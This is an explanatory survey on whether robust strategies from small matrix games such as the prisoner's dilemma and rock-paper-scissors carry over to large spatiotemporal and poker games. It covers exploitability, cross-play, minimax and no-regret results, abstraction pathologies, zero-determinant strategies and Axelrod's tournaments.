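# Do robust strategies learned in small matrix games carry over to large games in space and time?

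## Small games, large games and what it means for a strategy to be robust

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs (agents) learn by trial and error in a world they share. How well an agent's actions work depends on what the others do, so an agent that learned with one set of partners or opponents may do badly with another. Researchers call an agent robust if it keeps doing well when the others change. They often develop methods for robustness in games small enough to write as a table of payoffs, then claim or hope that the robustness will hold in games with movement, long horizons and hidden information. Whether it does depends a good deal on the meaning of "robust" and "hold", and researchers use both words loosely.

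### From payoff tables to Markov games

In a matrix game, also called a normal-form game, the players each pick one action at the same time, and a table gives their payoffs. The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

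The row player scores more by defecting whatever the column player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, and the same is true for the column player. Two self-interested players therefore get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list the conditions that make a two-action game this kind of dilemma. Mutual cooperation must score higher than mutual defection, than being exploited, and than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (here 3 against an average of 2.5). Players must also have at least one of two reasons to defect, both of which are present in the prisoner's dilemma. One is greed, which applies when exploiting a cooperator scores higher than cooperating with one. The other is fear, which applies when mutual defection scores higher than being the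 only cooperator.

The prisoner's dilemma is also a general-sum game, meaning that the payoffs need not cancel out and both players can gain together. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, since the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and both get 0 for a tie. Any fixed choice loses to an opponent who spots it, so it is safer to use a mixed strategy, which picks actions at random with set probabilities, in this case one third each. When both players do that, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, which shows that an equilibrium can be a poor outcome for every player.

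A repeated game is the same matrix game played many times by players who can remember earlier rounds. Memory makes retaliation possible, as in tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Memory can also make the set of possible strategies enormous, even when the matrix is small. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a player who remembers only the last ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors can face about 3.5 billion different situations.

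A Markov game, or stochastic game, adds a world that changes. It has four ingredients:

- a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and everyone's actions;
- a reward function for each player.

If players see only part of the world, an observation function determines what each one sees. A player's policy maps observations to probabilities over actions, and the player tries to maximise its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A matrix game is the special case with a single state that every player sees in full.

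The general case is very different from the special case. In the gridworlds that Leibo and colleagues built, a policy takes in a window of 16 by 21 coloured squares at each of 1,000 steps and returns one of eight elementary actions, such as stepping left or firing a beam. None of these actions is "cooperate", because cooperation is a property of the whole course of action and comes in degrees. Games like this, where players move through a space over many steps, are called spatiotemporal games.

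### A matrix game inside a gridworld

A large game built around a known small one helps researchers study how space and time affect a strategy. Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2019) devised the standard construction in *OPtions as REsponses*. Their game, Running With Scissors, puts two players on a grid of 13 by 21 squares with 36 tiles of rock, paper or scissors. Each player sees only a 4 by 4 area. Walking over a tile adds it to the player's inventory, and when one player tags the other, their inventories determine the score through the ordinary rock-paper-scissors payoff table. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that tests agents among unfamiliar partners, extended the mechanism to other payoff tables under the label "in the matrix".

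In the prisoner's dilemma version, the tiles are Cooperate and Defect tokens. When two players meet, each plays a mixed strategy in which the probability of an action is the share of that action's tokens in the player's inventory. If the first player holds 1 Cooperate and 3 Defect tokens and the second holds 2 of each, the first cooperates with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.5.

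| Outcome | Probability | To first player | To second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.125 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second defects | 0.125 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the first defects | 0.375 | 5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |

Weighting the payoffs by their probabilities gives expected values of 2.625 for the first player and 1.375 for the second. The environment awards these values directly rather than sampling an outcome.

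The dilemma remains when the matrix game is embedded in a larger one. If one player's share of Cooperate tokens is *p* and the other's is *q*, the first earns 1 − *p* + 4*q* − *pq*, which falls as *p* rises for any *q*. Within a single encounter, every extra Cooperate token therefore lowers its holder's payoff and raises the partner's. But pure strategies are harder to play. In Melting Pot each inventory starts with one token of every kind, so a player who picks up five Defect tokens and nothing else still cooperates with probability one in seven. Getting closer to a pure strategy means collecting more tokens, which takes time, and the other player may start the encounter first.

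The players also cannot see each other's inventories, and each sees only a patch of the map, so each must infer what the other is doing from indirect signs, such as which tokens have gone missing. *DeepMind Lab2D* (Beattie, Köppe and colleagues, 2020), which describes the software behind a later version of Running With Scissors, notes that this lets players scout and feint, which the table cannot represent. It also notes that an agent must learn how to "play rock" as well as when to. Finding the right tiles, avoiding the wrong ones and lining up the beam take a kind of motor skill, and an agent with excellent strategic judgement will still lose if it navigates poorly.

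Players on a grid can also interfere with each other physically. One player can easily remove the other's opportunities to defect and so produce cooperation, which no player can do in a matrix game. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) observed one of their trained agents picking up almost all the tokens early on, especially the Defect tokens, which left its partner with little but Cooperate tokens to collect.

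However, a bigger map does not guarantee a harder problem. Khan and colleagues randomised the positions of the tokens because they found evidence that agents could manage without memory when the layout was fixed, as they can in some much larger environments. Two large games can also share a payoff table and still behave differently. Leibo and colleagues studied Gathering, where players compete for apples and can temporarily knock each other out of play, and Wolfpack, where two wolves hunt a prey and share the reward if both are nearby when it is caught. They estimated the long-run payoffs of cooperative and defecting policies in each game, and both games reduced to a prisoner's dilemma. Yet the same experimental change could encourage cooperation in one game and discourage it in the other, so the payoff table alone was not enough to predict the response.

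### Four measures of robustness

Exploitability is the strictest of the usual measures of robustness. It is how much more the best possible opponent can win against a fixed strategy than the value of the game, which is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1 per round. One who chooses rock half the time and splits the rest evenly has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Playing each action a third of the time reduces exploitability to zero.

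The term "exploitability" traditionally applies only to two-player zero-sum games, as *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it more broadly. It takes a complete set of strategies, one per player, and averages what each player could gain by switching to its best reply. That average is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In a general-sum game, it measures stability but gives little indication of whether anyone is doing well, since two players who always defect in the prisoner's dilemma also have an average of zero.

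A second measure is average return against a population. Lanctot and colleagues used 43 programs, most of them from two competitions held in the early 2000s, and scored each player by its mean result over 1,000 rounds against a randomly drawn member. Their paper also reports a third measure, the worst case over a stated set, which here is the largest average loss to any one of the 43. Some of the results, in points per 1,000-round match:

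| Player | Average return | Largest loss to one member |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| PhasenBott | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Shofar | 152.01 | 16.87 |
| Uniform random play | 0.00 | 9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1000.00 |

Whether PhasenBott or Shofar is the better player depends on whether they are ranked by average return or by exploitability. Random play has an exploitability of exactly zero in theory, the lowest possible. (The measured 9.31 comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates and from the predictability of random number generators.) But it wins nothing on average, even against an opponent that always plays rock, while Greenberg, which tries to predict its opponents, takes 288 points from the average opponent and is still hard to exploit. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that neither average return nor exploitability is generally enough alone, and these results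 support them.

A program's worst loss against a stated set of opponents can understate its weakness, because an opponent outside the set may beat it by more. When the same researchers trained new learning agents to beat each program, the average worst loss rose from 316 to 420. Testing against the population of 43 had missed about a quarter of the weakness that the eight learning agents found, and the learning agents may have missed more.

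Taking the worst case over all possible partners gives a useless answer in cooperative games. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show this with a small game in which one of the partner's actions, E, yields −1 whatever the first player does. Every strategy then has the same worst case of −1, so the first player can't use the worst case to choose between them. They propose admitting only rational partners, meaning those whose play is a best reply to something the first player might do. This excludes E, and the first player can now guarantee 0.5 by mixing its two actions evenly. Any claim of worst-case robustness in a game with common interests should therefore specify which partners are admissible.

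The fourth measure, cross-play, pairs agents from separate training runs. It reveals a failure that self-play (training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself) tends to hide. In a game where two players earn 1 if they choose the same one of three colours and 0 otherwise, one training run might settle on red and another on blue. Each agent then scores 1 with its own training partner, but a red player paired with a blue one scores 0.

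Cross-play results can also differ sharply from average return. Khan and colleagues tested Good Shepherd (GS), a method for opponent shaping, which means learning to act in ways that lead other learners to behave as the shaper wants. In the gridworld prisoner's dilemma, GS scored 16.16 per episode with ordinary learners, 20.23 with an agent from a rival shaping method, and 0 with another GS agent. Its score with ordinary learners is therefore not enough to judge whether GS is robust.

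### Why researchers start small

The plainest reason is that small games have solutions that are known or easy to compute. Lanctot and colleagues chose rock-paper-scissors because its optimal strategy is well known, so any departure from it is visible. In a single-round matrix game, a best response is also easy to find by reading along the table and picking the largest number. In a large game, finding the best response to a fixed agent is a hard learning problem, and training an attacker gives only a lower bound on what a perfect attacker would achieve. Repeating a small game is enough to make the problem hard again. The 420 points above come from trained attackers because the exact figure can take too much computation to find.

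Without exact measurement, researchers can rank algorithms wrongly for years. For about a decade they built specialised algorithms for games with hidden information because they believed that simple self-play learning fails in them. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for five games they class as large, and compared learning algorithms over more than 7,000 training runs. The specialised algorithms did not outperform generic methods in these tests. The programs also show that exact measurement is possible some way beyond toy games.

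Large games also take a lot of computation to study. Khan and colleagues report that training one shaping method on the gridworld prisoner's dilemma took about five days on eight graphics processors, and their 8 by 8 grid was much smaller than the 23 by 15 grid in Melting Pot. Few groups can repeat such a run hundreds of times to see how much the result depends on luck.

Small games also make the cause of a bad score easier to identify. An agent that scores badly in a matrix game chose badly. In Running With Scissors, as Vezhnevets and colleagues stress, a low reward may come from choosing the wrong strategy or from carrying out the right one clumsily, and the score alone does not show which. Matrix games have the advantage of clarity, but that is also the reason to doubt them, because the clarity comes from removing the things that go wrong in larger games.

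### What can carry over

Researchers use "transfer" for at least three things.

Policy transfer reuses the learned behaviour unchanged in the larger game. This is rarely possible when moving from a matrix game to a gridworld, because the inputs and outputs differ. A tit-for-tat policy takes the partner's last move as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect", whereas a gridworld policy must take coloured squares as input and return a step or a turn. Someone has to add a component that estimates whether the partner has been cooperating, and others that carry out a cooperative or a defecting plan. These additions can fail even if the strategy is sound, so they may be the cause of a poor result in the larger game, and they also contribute to a good one.

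Rule transfer reuses a component learned in a small game to train new policies in a larger one. The component might be an update rule, which determines how an agent changes after experience, or a selector that picks the next training opponent. Such components can take abstract inputs, such as the scores of policies against one another, which have the same form whatever the size of the game.

Method transfer is the weakest of the three and by far the most common in published work. It means running the same human-designed algorithm again from scratch in the large game. For example, Khan and colleagues trained their method, Shaper, separately in the matrix games and the gridworlds, so nothing learned in the small games carried over to the large ones. Even the network size differed, with 1,104 parameters in the matrix games and 21,896 in the gridworlds. Success in both is good evidence for the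 algorithm, but it is no evidence that a robust strategy from the small game would remain robust in the large one.

Even if no policy or rule carries over, a small game would still be useful if researchers could learn from it which method to prefer in the large one. Khan and colleagues compared three shaping methods with ordinary learners in both sizes of game. They used the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The figures are mean rewards to the shaping agent, per round in the matrix games and per episode in the gridworlds, so only the order within each row is comparable. The matrix prisoner's dilemma here uses payoffs from −3 to 0.

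| Game | Shaper | M-FOS | GS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, matrix | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, gridworld | 22.44 | 15.49 | 16.16 |
| Matching pennies, matrix | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Matching pennies, gridworld | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Shaper still scores highest in the prisoner's dilemma, but M-FOS (an earlier method that Shaper simplifies) and GS swap ranks. The difference between the M-FOS and GS means is small relative to the spread of the results, but their medians are further apart, at 10.47 for M-FOS and 15.24 for GS. In the Coin Game, another gridworld dilemma, GS scores higher than both other methods, with 5.44 compared with 4.63 for Shaper.

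The order in matching pennies also holds in the gridworld, at least by the means. Shaper and M-FOS are too close to separate there, though, and their medians are in the reverse order. The zero for GS clearly carries over, and the researchers' explanation for it does not depend on the size of the game. Shaping an opponent in matching pennies takes memory, they argue, and GS remembers one step at most. The Coin Game result fits this explanation, since the positions of players and coins there often reveal what a player has just done, so an agent can do without memory.

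## What theory guarantees in a small game and what is lost in a larger one

### The minimax guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can guarantee a minimum score whatever the opponent does. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) gives a small example in which the row player has two actions and the column player has four. Each number in the payoff matrix is the amount the row player gains and the column player loses.

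| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Always playing A guarantees the row player a payoff of 0, and always playing B guarantees 5. Mixing the two guarantees slightly more. If the row player chooses B with probability *p*, it earns 8 − 3*p* against c and 6*p* against d. Both equal 5⅓ at *p* = 8/9, and the row player earns more than that against a and b. The column player can hold the row player to 5⅓ by playing c two-thirds of the time and d one-third.

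The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928, says that these two numbers always match in a finite zero-sum game. If *u* is the first player's expected payoff, and *s* and *t* are the two players' mixed strategies, then

max over *s* of min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*) = min over *t* of max over *s* of *u*(*s*, *t*) = *v*

where *v* is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy earns at least *v* against every opponent, including one who knows the strategy in advance, so its exploitability is zero. The theorem also covers finite games with many moves and hidden information, so it does not stop at matrix games.

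General-sum games have no equivalent. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by cooperating on a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A player who picks Stag because it belongs to the better equilibrium gets 0 if the other picks Hare, so an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the equilibrium payoff. Hare guarantees 3, and a player in any finite game can find a guaranteed payoff like this by assuming that everyone else is trying to minimize what that player gets. In a zero-sum game the other player really is trying to do that, so the guaranteed payoff is also the most one can expect against perfect play. In a general-sum game it can be far below what both players could get. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it is 1, which a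 player secures by always defecting.

More players make this worse. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) studies a principal, such as a government setting taxes, who commits to a policy before several others respond. Their responses form a game among themselves that may have infinitely many equilibria, and a robust policy has to do well in the worst of them. Finding the worst one is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, but Zhao and colleagues prove that it can be approximated efficiently in a class called smooth games.

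### What no-regret learners reach

A weaker result holds for any number of players and any payoffs. A player's regret is how much higher its total payoff would have been if it had played the best single action in every round. Simple learning rules make the average regret per round shrink towards zero whatever the other players do. One of them, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight for each action, raises the weights of actions that would have done well, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight.

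If every player's average regret vanishes, their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCE). A CCE is a joint distribution of play from which no player gains by switching in advance to one fixed action. The proof takes only a few lines. Let *a*ᵗ be everyone's actions in round *t*, and suppose that player *i*'s average regret after *T* rounds is at most ε. Then for every fixed action *b*,

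(average over *t* of *i*'s payoff from *b* against the others' actions in *a*ᵗ) − (average over *t* of *i*'s payoff from *a*ᵗ) ≤ ε

If we draw one of the *T* rounds at random, the players' actions in it follow a joint distribution, and the two averages above are expected payoffs under that distribution. The inequality therefore means that player *i* would gain at most ε by switching to *b*. If this is true for every player and every *b*, the distribution is by definition an approximate CCE, and the approximation becomes exact as ε goes to zero.

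In a two-player zero-sum game, this is enough to recover the minimax guarantee. Each player's average payoff approaches the value of the game, and each player's average strategy approaches an unexploitable one. Some poker solvers minimise regret for this reason. In other games, a CCE guarantees much less. In the stag hunt, one CCE is a shared coin flip between both players hunting stag and both hunting hare, which gives each an average payoff of 3.5. Payoffs in other CCEs of the game range from 3 to 4 each. The only CCE of the one-round prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so learners there can fully meet the guarantee and still earn only 1 each.

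The result also describes learners who trained together and keep adjusting. It guarantees nothing about a learner if a researcher freezes its strategy and pairs it with a stranger. Regret is also calculated as if the other players would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. Someone who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, but has no regret, because no fixed action would have scored more against the moves tit-for-tat actually made. Always cooperating would have changed those moves and earned 3 a round.

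### A large game as an enormous matrix

Any finite game of fixed length can be turned into a matrix game. Each row is a complete plan for what one player will do in every situation it could face, and each column is such a plan for the other player. Each entry is the expected payoff when those two plans are played against each other. In principle, then, everything above also applies to the large game.

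In practice the matrix is far too big. Suppose two players move on a 5 by 5 grid and each sees both positions, which gives 25 × 25 = 625 states. With five actions (four directions and staying put), one player has 5^625 deterministic policies, or about 10^437, even counting only policies that ignore how many steps remain.

With 5^625 actions, multiplicative weights would be impractical because of the computation in each round, not the number of rounds. For *m* actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version has an average regret of at most √(ln *m* / (2*T*)) after *T* rounds. The logarithm of 5^625 is only about 1,006, so roughly 50,000 rounds would bring the bound down to 0.1. But the learner would have to update about 10^437 weights in every round.

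Often there is a better way to represent the game. If the grid game is zero-sum and both players see everything, a computer can solve it by working backwards from the last step, solving one 5 by 5 matrix game at each state. This method fails when players see only part of the world, because the best move then depends on what each player has seen and can infer. For such games, Waugh and colleagues used the sequence form in their poker experiments. It lists a player's possible sequences of moves instead of its complete plans, and a linear program can then find an equilibrium.

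The sequence form grows with the number of possible histories, which is a great improvement but still too large for long games. The 5 by 5 grid has 25 joint moves per step, so there are about 10^28 histories after 20 steps. Waugh and colleagues report that linear programming could handle poker games with about 10^8 states and that newer methods had reached 10^12 by 2009. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, the smallest poker variant that people commonly play, has about 10^18 states.

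Researchers therefore solve a simplified game and hope that the solution works in the real one. They can leave out actions, merge situations that look similar, or build a payoff table from a sample of trained policies. Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* that the last method's results depend on the sample.

### When the small game lacks an action

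Leaving out a single action can break the minimax guarantee. Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, the well. Rock and scissors fall into the well and lose, while paper covers it and wins.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Well | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each is unexploitable in the original game. If the game gains a fourth action, "well", which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper, an opponent who always plays it wins two rounds in three against this strategy and loses the third. The strategy then loses 1/3 a round on average. The new equilibrium plays paper, scissors and well a third of the time each. It never plays rock, because well scores at least as high as rock against every action. The old strategy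 therefore needs more than a small adjustment, since it has to drop an action it used a third of the time.

The result also depends on which player has the extra action. If only the opponent can choose "well", the other player's best strategy is to mix rock, paper and scissors in the proportions 3:4:2, which still loses an average of 1/9 of a point per round. Retraining would not remove this loss, because the larger game is worse for that player.

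Other additions are harmless. Omidshafiei and colleagues analyse rock-paper-scissors with a second copy of rock, which leaves the game's structure unchanged, and the original strategy stays unexploitable. The number of new actions is therefore a poor guide to whether a strategy becomes exploitable. A gridworld adds thousands of new routes to the same token, most of which are like the second rock. It also adds a few actions that are like the well, such as collecting the Defect tokens before the partner can reach them, as one of Khan and colleagues' agents did.

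The Double Oracle algorithm, which Omidshafiei and colleagues use to measure how hard games are to solve, finds missing actions systematically. It solves a small part of the game, finds the best reply to that solution in the full game, and adds the reply to the part. In the example, it would find that well is the best reply to the uniform strategy, add it, solve again and stop, since nothing beats the new equilibrium. But it has to find best replies in the full game, which is the hard part when the game is large.

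### Finer models and weaker poker strategies

Waugh and colleagues tested whether a more detailed simplification of a game gives a safer strategy than a cruder one. They used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards (two jacks, two queens and two kings). Each player gets one private card, and a community card appears between two rounds of betting. The game is small enough that they could solve a simplified version and then compute the strategy's exact exploitability in the full game.

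They simplified the fixed-bet version by merging cards, and the no-limit version by allowing fewer bet sizes. The figures are in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| Simplified game, the same for both players | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|
| Fixed bets: jack and queen look the same | 272.2 |
| Fixed bets: all three private cards distinct | 359.9 |
| No-limit: the only bet is all-in | 238.0 |
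| No-limit: all-in or the size of the pot | 373.3 |
| No-limit: all-in, half, full or double the pot | 94.0 |

Letting both players distinguish a jack from a queen increased the resulting strategy's exploitability by about a third, and adding a second bet size increased it by more than half. Because a game can have several equilibria and the solver might have found a highly exploitable one, the researchers also computed the least exploitable equilibrium of the game with the finer card distinction. Its exploitability was still 357.7.

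Their 2 by 4 matrix shows how this happens. If the simplified game gives the column player only a and b, any strategy that plays B at least 5/8 of the time is an equilibrium strategy for the row player, including the 8/9 that is optimal in the full game. Even the worst strategy in that range guarantees 3.75 in the full game. If c is added, the only equilibrium strategy plays B 6/11 of the time, which guarantees just 3.27 in the full game because the column player can respond with d. The row player plays B less often to protect itself against c, but doesn't account for d because the simplified game still omits it.

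Giving the row player more options can be just as harmful. If it can only play B and the column player can only play c, it is guaranteed 5 in the full game. If it can also play A, it will exploit the simplified opponent by switching to A, which earns 8 against c. But A earns nothing against d, which the column player can play in the full game.

Waugh and colleagues prove that refinement is safe when the opponent keeps every option and all the information it has in the full game. The solver then maximises the true worst case, and a larger set of strategies to choose from cannot lower that maximum. In the poker results, a player who knew nothing about its private card except whether it matched the community card was exploitable for only 219.3 when solved against a full opponent, less than either fixed-bet strategy in the table. However, a game with even one unsimplified player is usually still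 too large to solve.

The results do not show that more detail is usually bad. The most detailed no-limit game in the table gave the best strategy, and Waugh and colleagues note that, roughly speaking, the program that solved the largest simplified game had won the annual computer poker competition each year. Those wins came against other programs, though, so the winners could still have had a large weakness that no rival had found. Waugh writes in *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games* that the assumption also fails on a second criterion, the number of mistakes a strategy makes.

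Later poker work reduced the problem in several ways. *Strategy Grafting in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Bard and Bowling) built more detailed strategies without solving a larger simplified game, by solving pieces separately and attaching them to a base strategy. *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall* (Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2009) let the player in the simplified game forget earlier information, which left room for more detail about the present. This gave up some theoretical guarantees but worked considerably better in practice. Researchers had mostly chosen bet sizes by rules of thumb, and *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games* (Kroer and Sandholm) derived bounds on how much the choice of sizes can weaken a strategy.

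The most convincing fixes relied less on the simplified game. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta essentially solved two-player limit hold'em without merging any cards whose differences matter strategically. Libratus, a program that beat professional players at no-limit hold'em in 2017, used a simplified game for its overall plan but recalculated its strategy later in each hand using the opponent's actual bets.

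### Controlling payoffs in a repeated game

In repeated general-sum games such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, one player can guarantee a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. Press and Dyson (2012) showed this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* and called the strategies that do it zero-determinant (ZD) strategies.

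These strategies remember only the previous round. Call the players X and Y, and let *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ be X's probabilities of cooperating after both cooperated, after only X did, after only Y did, and after neither did. Let *v*₁ to *v*₄ be the long-run shares of rounds with each of these outcomes. X cooperates in a share *v*₁ + *v*₂ of all rounds. That share must also equal *v*₁*p*₁ + *v*₂*p*₂ + *v*₃*p*₃ + *v*₄*p*₄, because X's choice in each round depends on the outcome of the one before. Subtracting one from the other gives

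*v*₁(*p*₁ − 1) + *v*₂(*p*₂ − 1) + *v*₃*p*₃ + *v*₄*p*₄ = 0

This equation holds whatever Y does, although Y can change the shares. X chooses its probabilities so that the coefficient for each of the four outcomes equals α × (X's payoff) + β × (Y's payoff) + γ. The equation then becomes α*s*ₓ + β*s*ᵧ + γ = 0, where *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ are the average scores. Press and Dyson derived this result using a determinant that becomes zero, which is why these are called zero-determinant strategies.

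One of their examples is an extortion strategy that makes X's gain three times as large as Y's, with both gains measured from the mutual-defection payoff of 1. In the table, *x* and *y* are the payoffs to X and Y in the previous round. Dividing the third column by 26 gives the coefficients.

| Previous round (X, Y) | *x*, *y* | (*x* − 1) − 3(*y* − 1) | X cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
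| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Y's best response is to cooperate every time, which earns Y about 1.91 and X about 3.73. If Y always defects, both get 1. X can also use a ZD strategy to fix Y's score at any value from 1 to 3, though X cannot fix its own score. Tit-for-tat is a ZD strategy that makes the two scores equal.

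This is an unusual kind of robustness, because X controls how the scores relate but not how high they are. If both players use the extortion strategy above, each demands three times the other's gain. Both can get this only if neither gains anything, so both end up with 1. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, computer players using ZD strategies enforced the predicted relation on human partners. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014) shows that a player can also enforce a linear relation when the game is noisy, and *On the implementation of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (2023) describes extensions to more players and more actions.

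All of this depends on playing the same game every round. Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory gives Y no advantage over X, but they explicitly require the allowed moves and payoffs to stay the same. A Markov game violates this condition if its payoffs depend on the state.

Even a very mild change can be enough. Nakamura and Ueda (2026), in *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma game*, study a game that alternates between two payoff tables and is a prisoner's dilemma on average. They prove that tit-for-tat does not always equalise the scores there, and that sometimes no ZD strategy does. For example, keep the usual payoffs except for mutual cooperation, which now pays 6 to the first player and 0 to the second in odd rounds, and the reverse in even rounds. The average is still 3 each. If the first player uses tit-for-tat, the second can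 repeat this cycle:

| Round | First player (tit-for-tat) | Second player | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 |
| Even | Cooperate | Cooperate | 0, 6 |
| Odd | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 |
| Even | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |

Over four rounds the tit-for-tat player gets 6 points and the partner gets 12. The partner averages 3 points a round, the same as if it always cooperated, so it can halve the tit-for-tat player's score without lowering its own. No ZD strategy can equalise the scores in this game either, by Nakamura and Ueda's criterion.

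A longer memory can restore control. Ueda (2026), in *Feedback autocratic strategies in stochastic games*, proposes a strategy that keeps a running total of the quantity it wants to hold near zero, such as its lead over the other player. When the total is zero or negative, the strategy picks the action that best raises it in the worst case, and when the total is positive, the action that best lowers it in the worst case. This works in the alternating game above, where Ueda's bound implies that neither player ever gets more than 18 points ahead. But both players can still score poorly. In Ueda's main example, a prisoner's dilemma with a good state and a bad state, the rule is to defect unless ahead. Two players who both follow it will defect forever, since neither ever gets ahead.

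The known extensions cover only a small part of what happens in large games. Ueda's results and those in Palasciano's *Autocratic Strategies of Multi-State Games* (2020) assume that the present state and the players' actions fully determine the next state. Palasciano gives an algorithm for approximating the values a player can enforce in each state. Checking whether a feedback strategy works requires examining every cycle of states that the opponent could force, and the number of cycles can grow exponentially with the number of states. The case of random transitions is an open problem for feedback strategies.

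Nakamura and Ueda identify a class of ZD strategies that work under any transitions between states, including random ones. To equalise scores this way, a player needs one action that never earns it less than the other player in the current round, whatever the state and whatever the other player does, and another that never earns it more. If every state is an ordinary symmetric prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the first kind of action and cooperating is the second. The gridworld prisoner's dilemma has no such actions. When two players meet there, the one with the smaller share of Cooperate tokens earns more, by five times the difference in their shares. They already hold those tokens when they meet, so no step, turn or beam in that round can change the result.

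## Experiments that stay inside small repeated games

Theorems that cover every possible opponent guarantee little in most general-sum games. Researchers can often learn more by choosing a set of strategies, playing each against every other and comparing the scores. More than forty years of such tournaments show how much the results depend on which strategies are included.

### Axelrod's tournaments

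In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited 14 researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to write programs that would play it repeatedly. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the program with the highest total score won. In a match, two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

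Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry, and it won with an average of 504 points a match. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) points out that it won without outscoring any of its opponents. It can't outscore an opponent because it defects only after the other player has defected, but it also never finishes more than 5 points behind. The program that won the most matches, 12, came eleventh on points because most of those matches were low-scoring.

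Tit-for-tat also owed its win to two other entries, Downing and Graaskamp, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". Eight programs were "nice", meaning never the first to defect, and they took the top eight places. They scored about 600 with one another, so their order depended mostly on their scores against the other programs, which included both kingmakers. The last column below gives each average, recalculated from the published scores without the kingmakers.

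| Final place | Score against Graaskamp | Score against Downing | Average, all matches | Average without the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 597 | 597 | 504 | 490 |
| 2 | 310 | 601 | 500 | 507 |
| 3 | 433 | 158 | 486 | 515 |
| 4 | 376 | 309 | 482 | 504 |
| 5 | 348 | 271 | 481 | 507 |
| 6 | 319 | 200 | 478 | 511 |
| 7 | 307 | 207 | 473 | 507 |
| 8 | 307 | 194 | 472 | 506 |

Without those two entrants, tit-for-tat would have come last among the nice programs, partly because it takes little advantage of weak opponents. It scored 441 against the random program, while the programs in seventh and eighth place each scored 598.

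Rapoport and colleagues kept all the entrants and changed the format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11.0% of these tournaments, and the runner-up in the original tournament won 30.0%.

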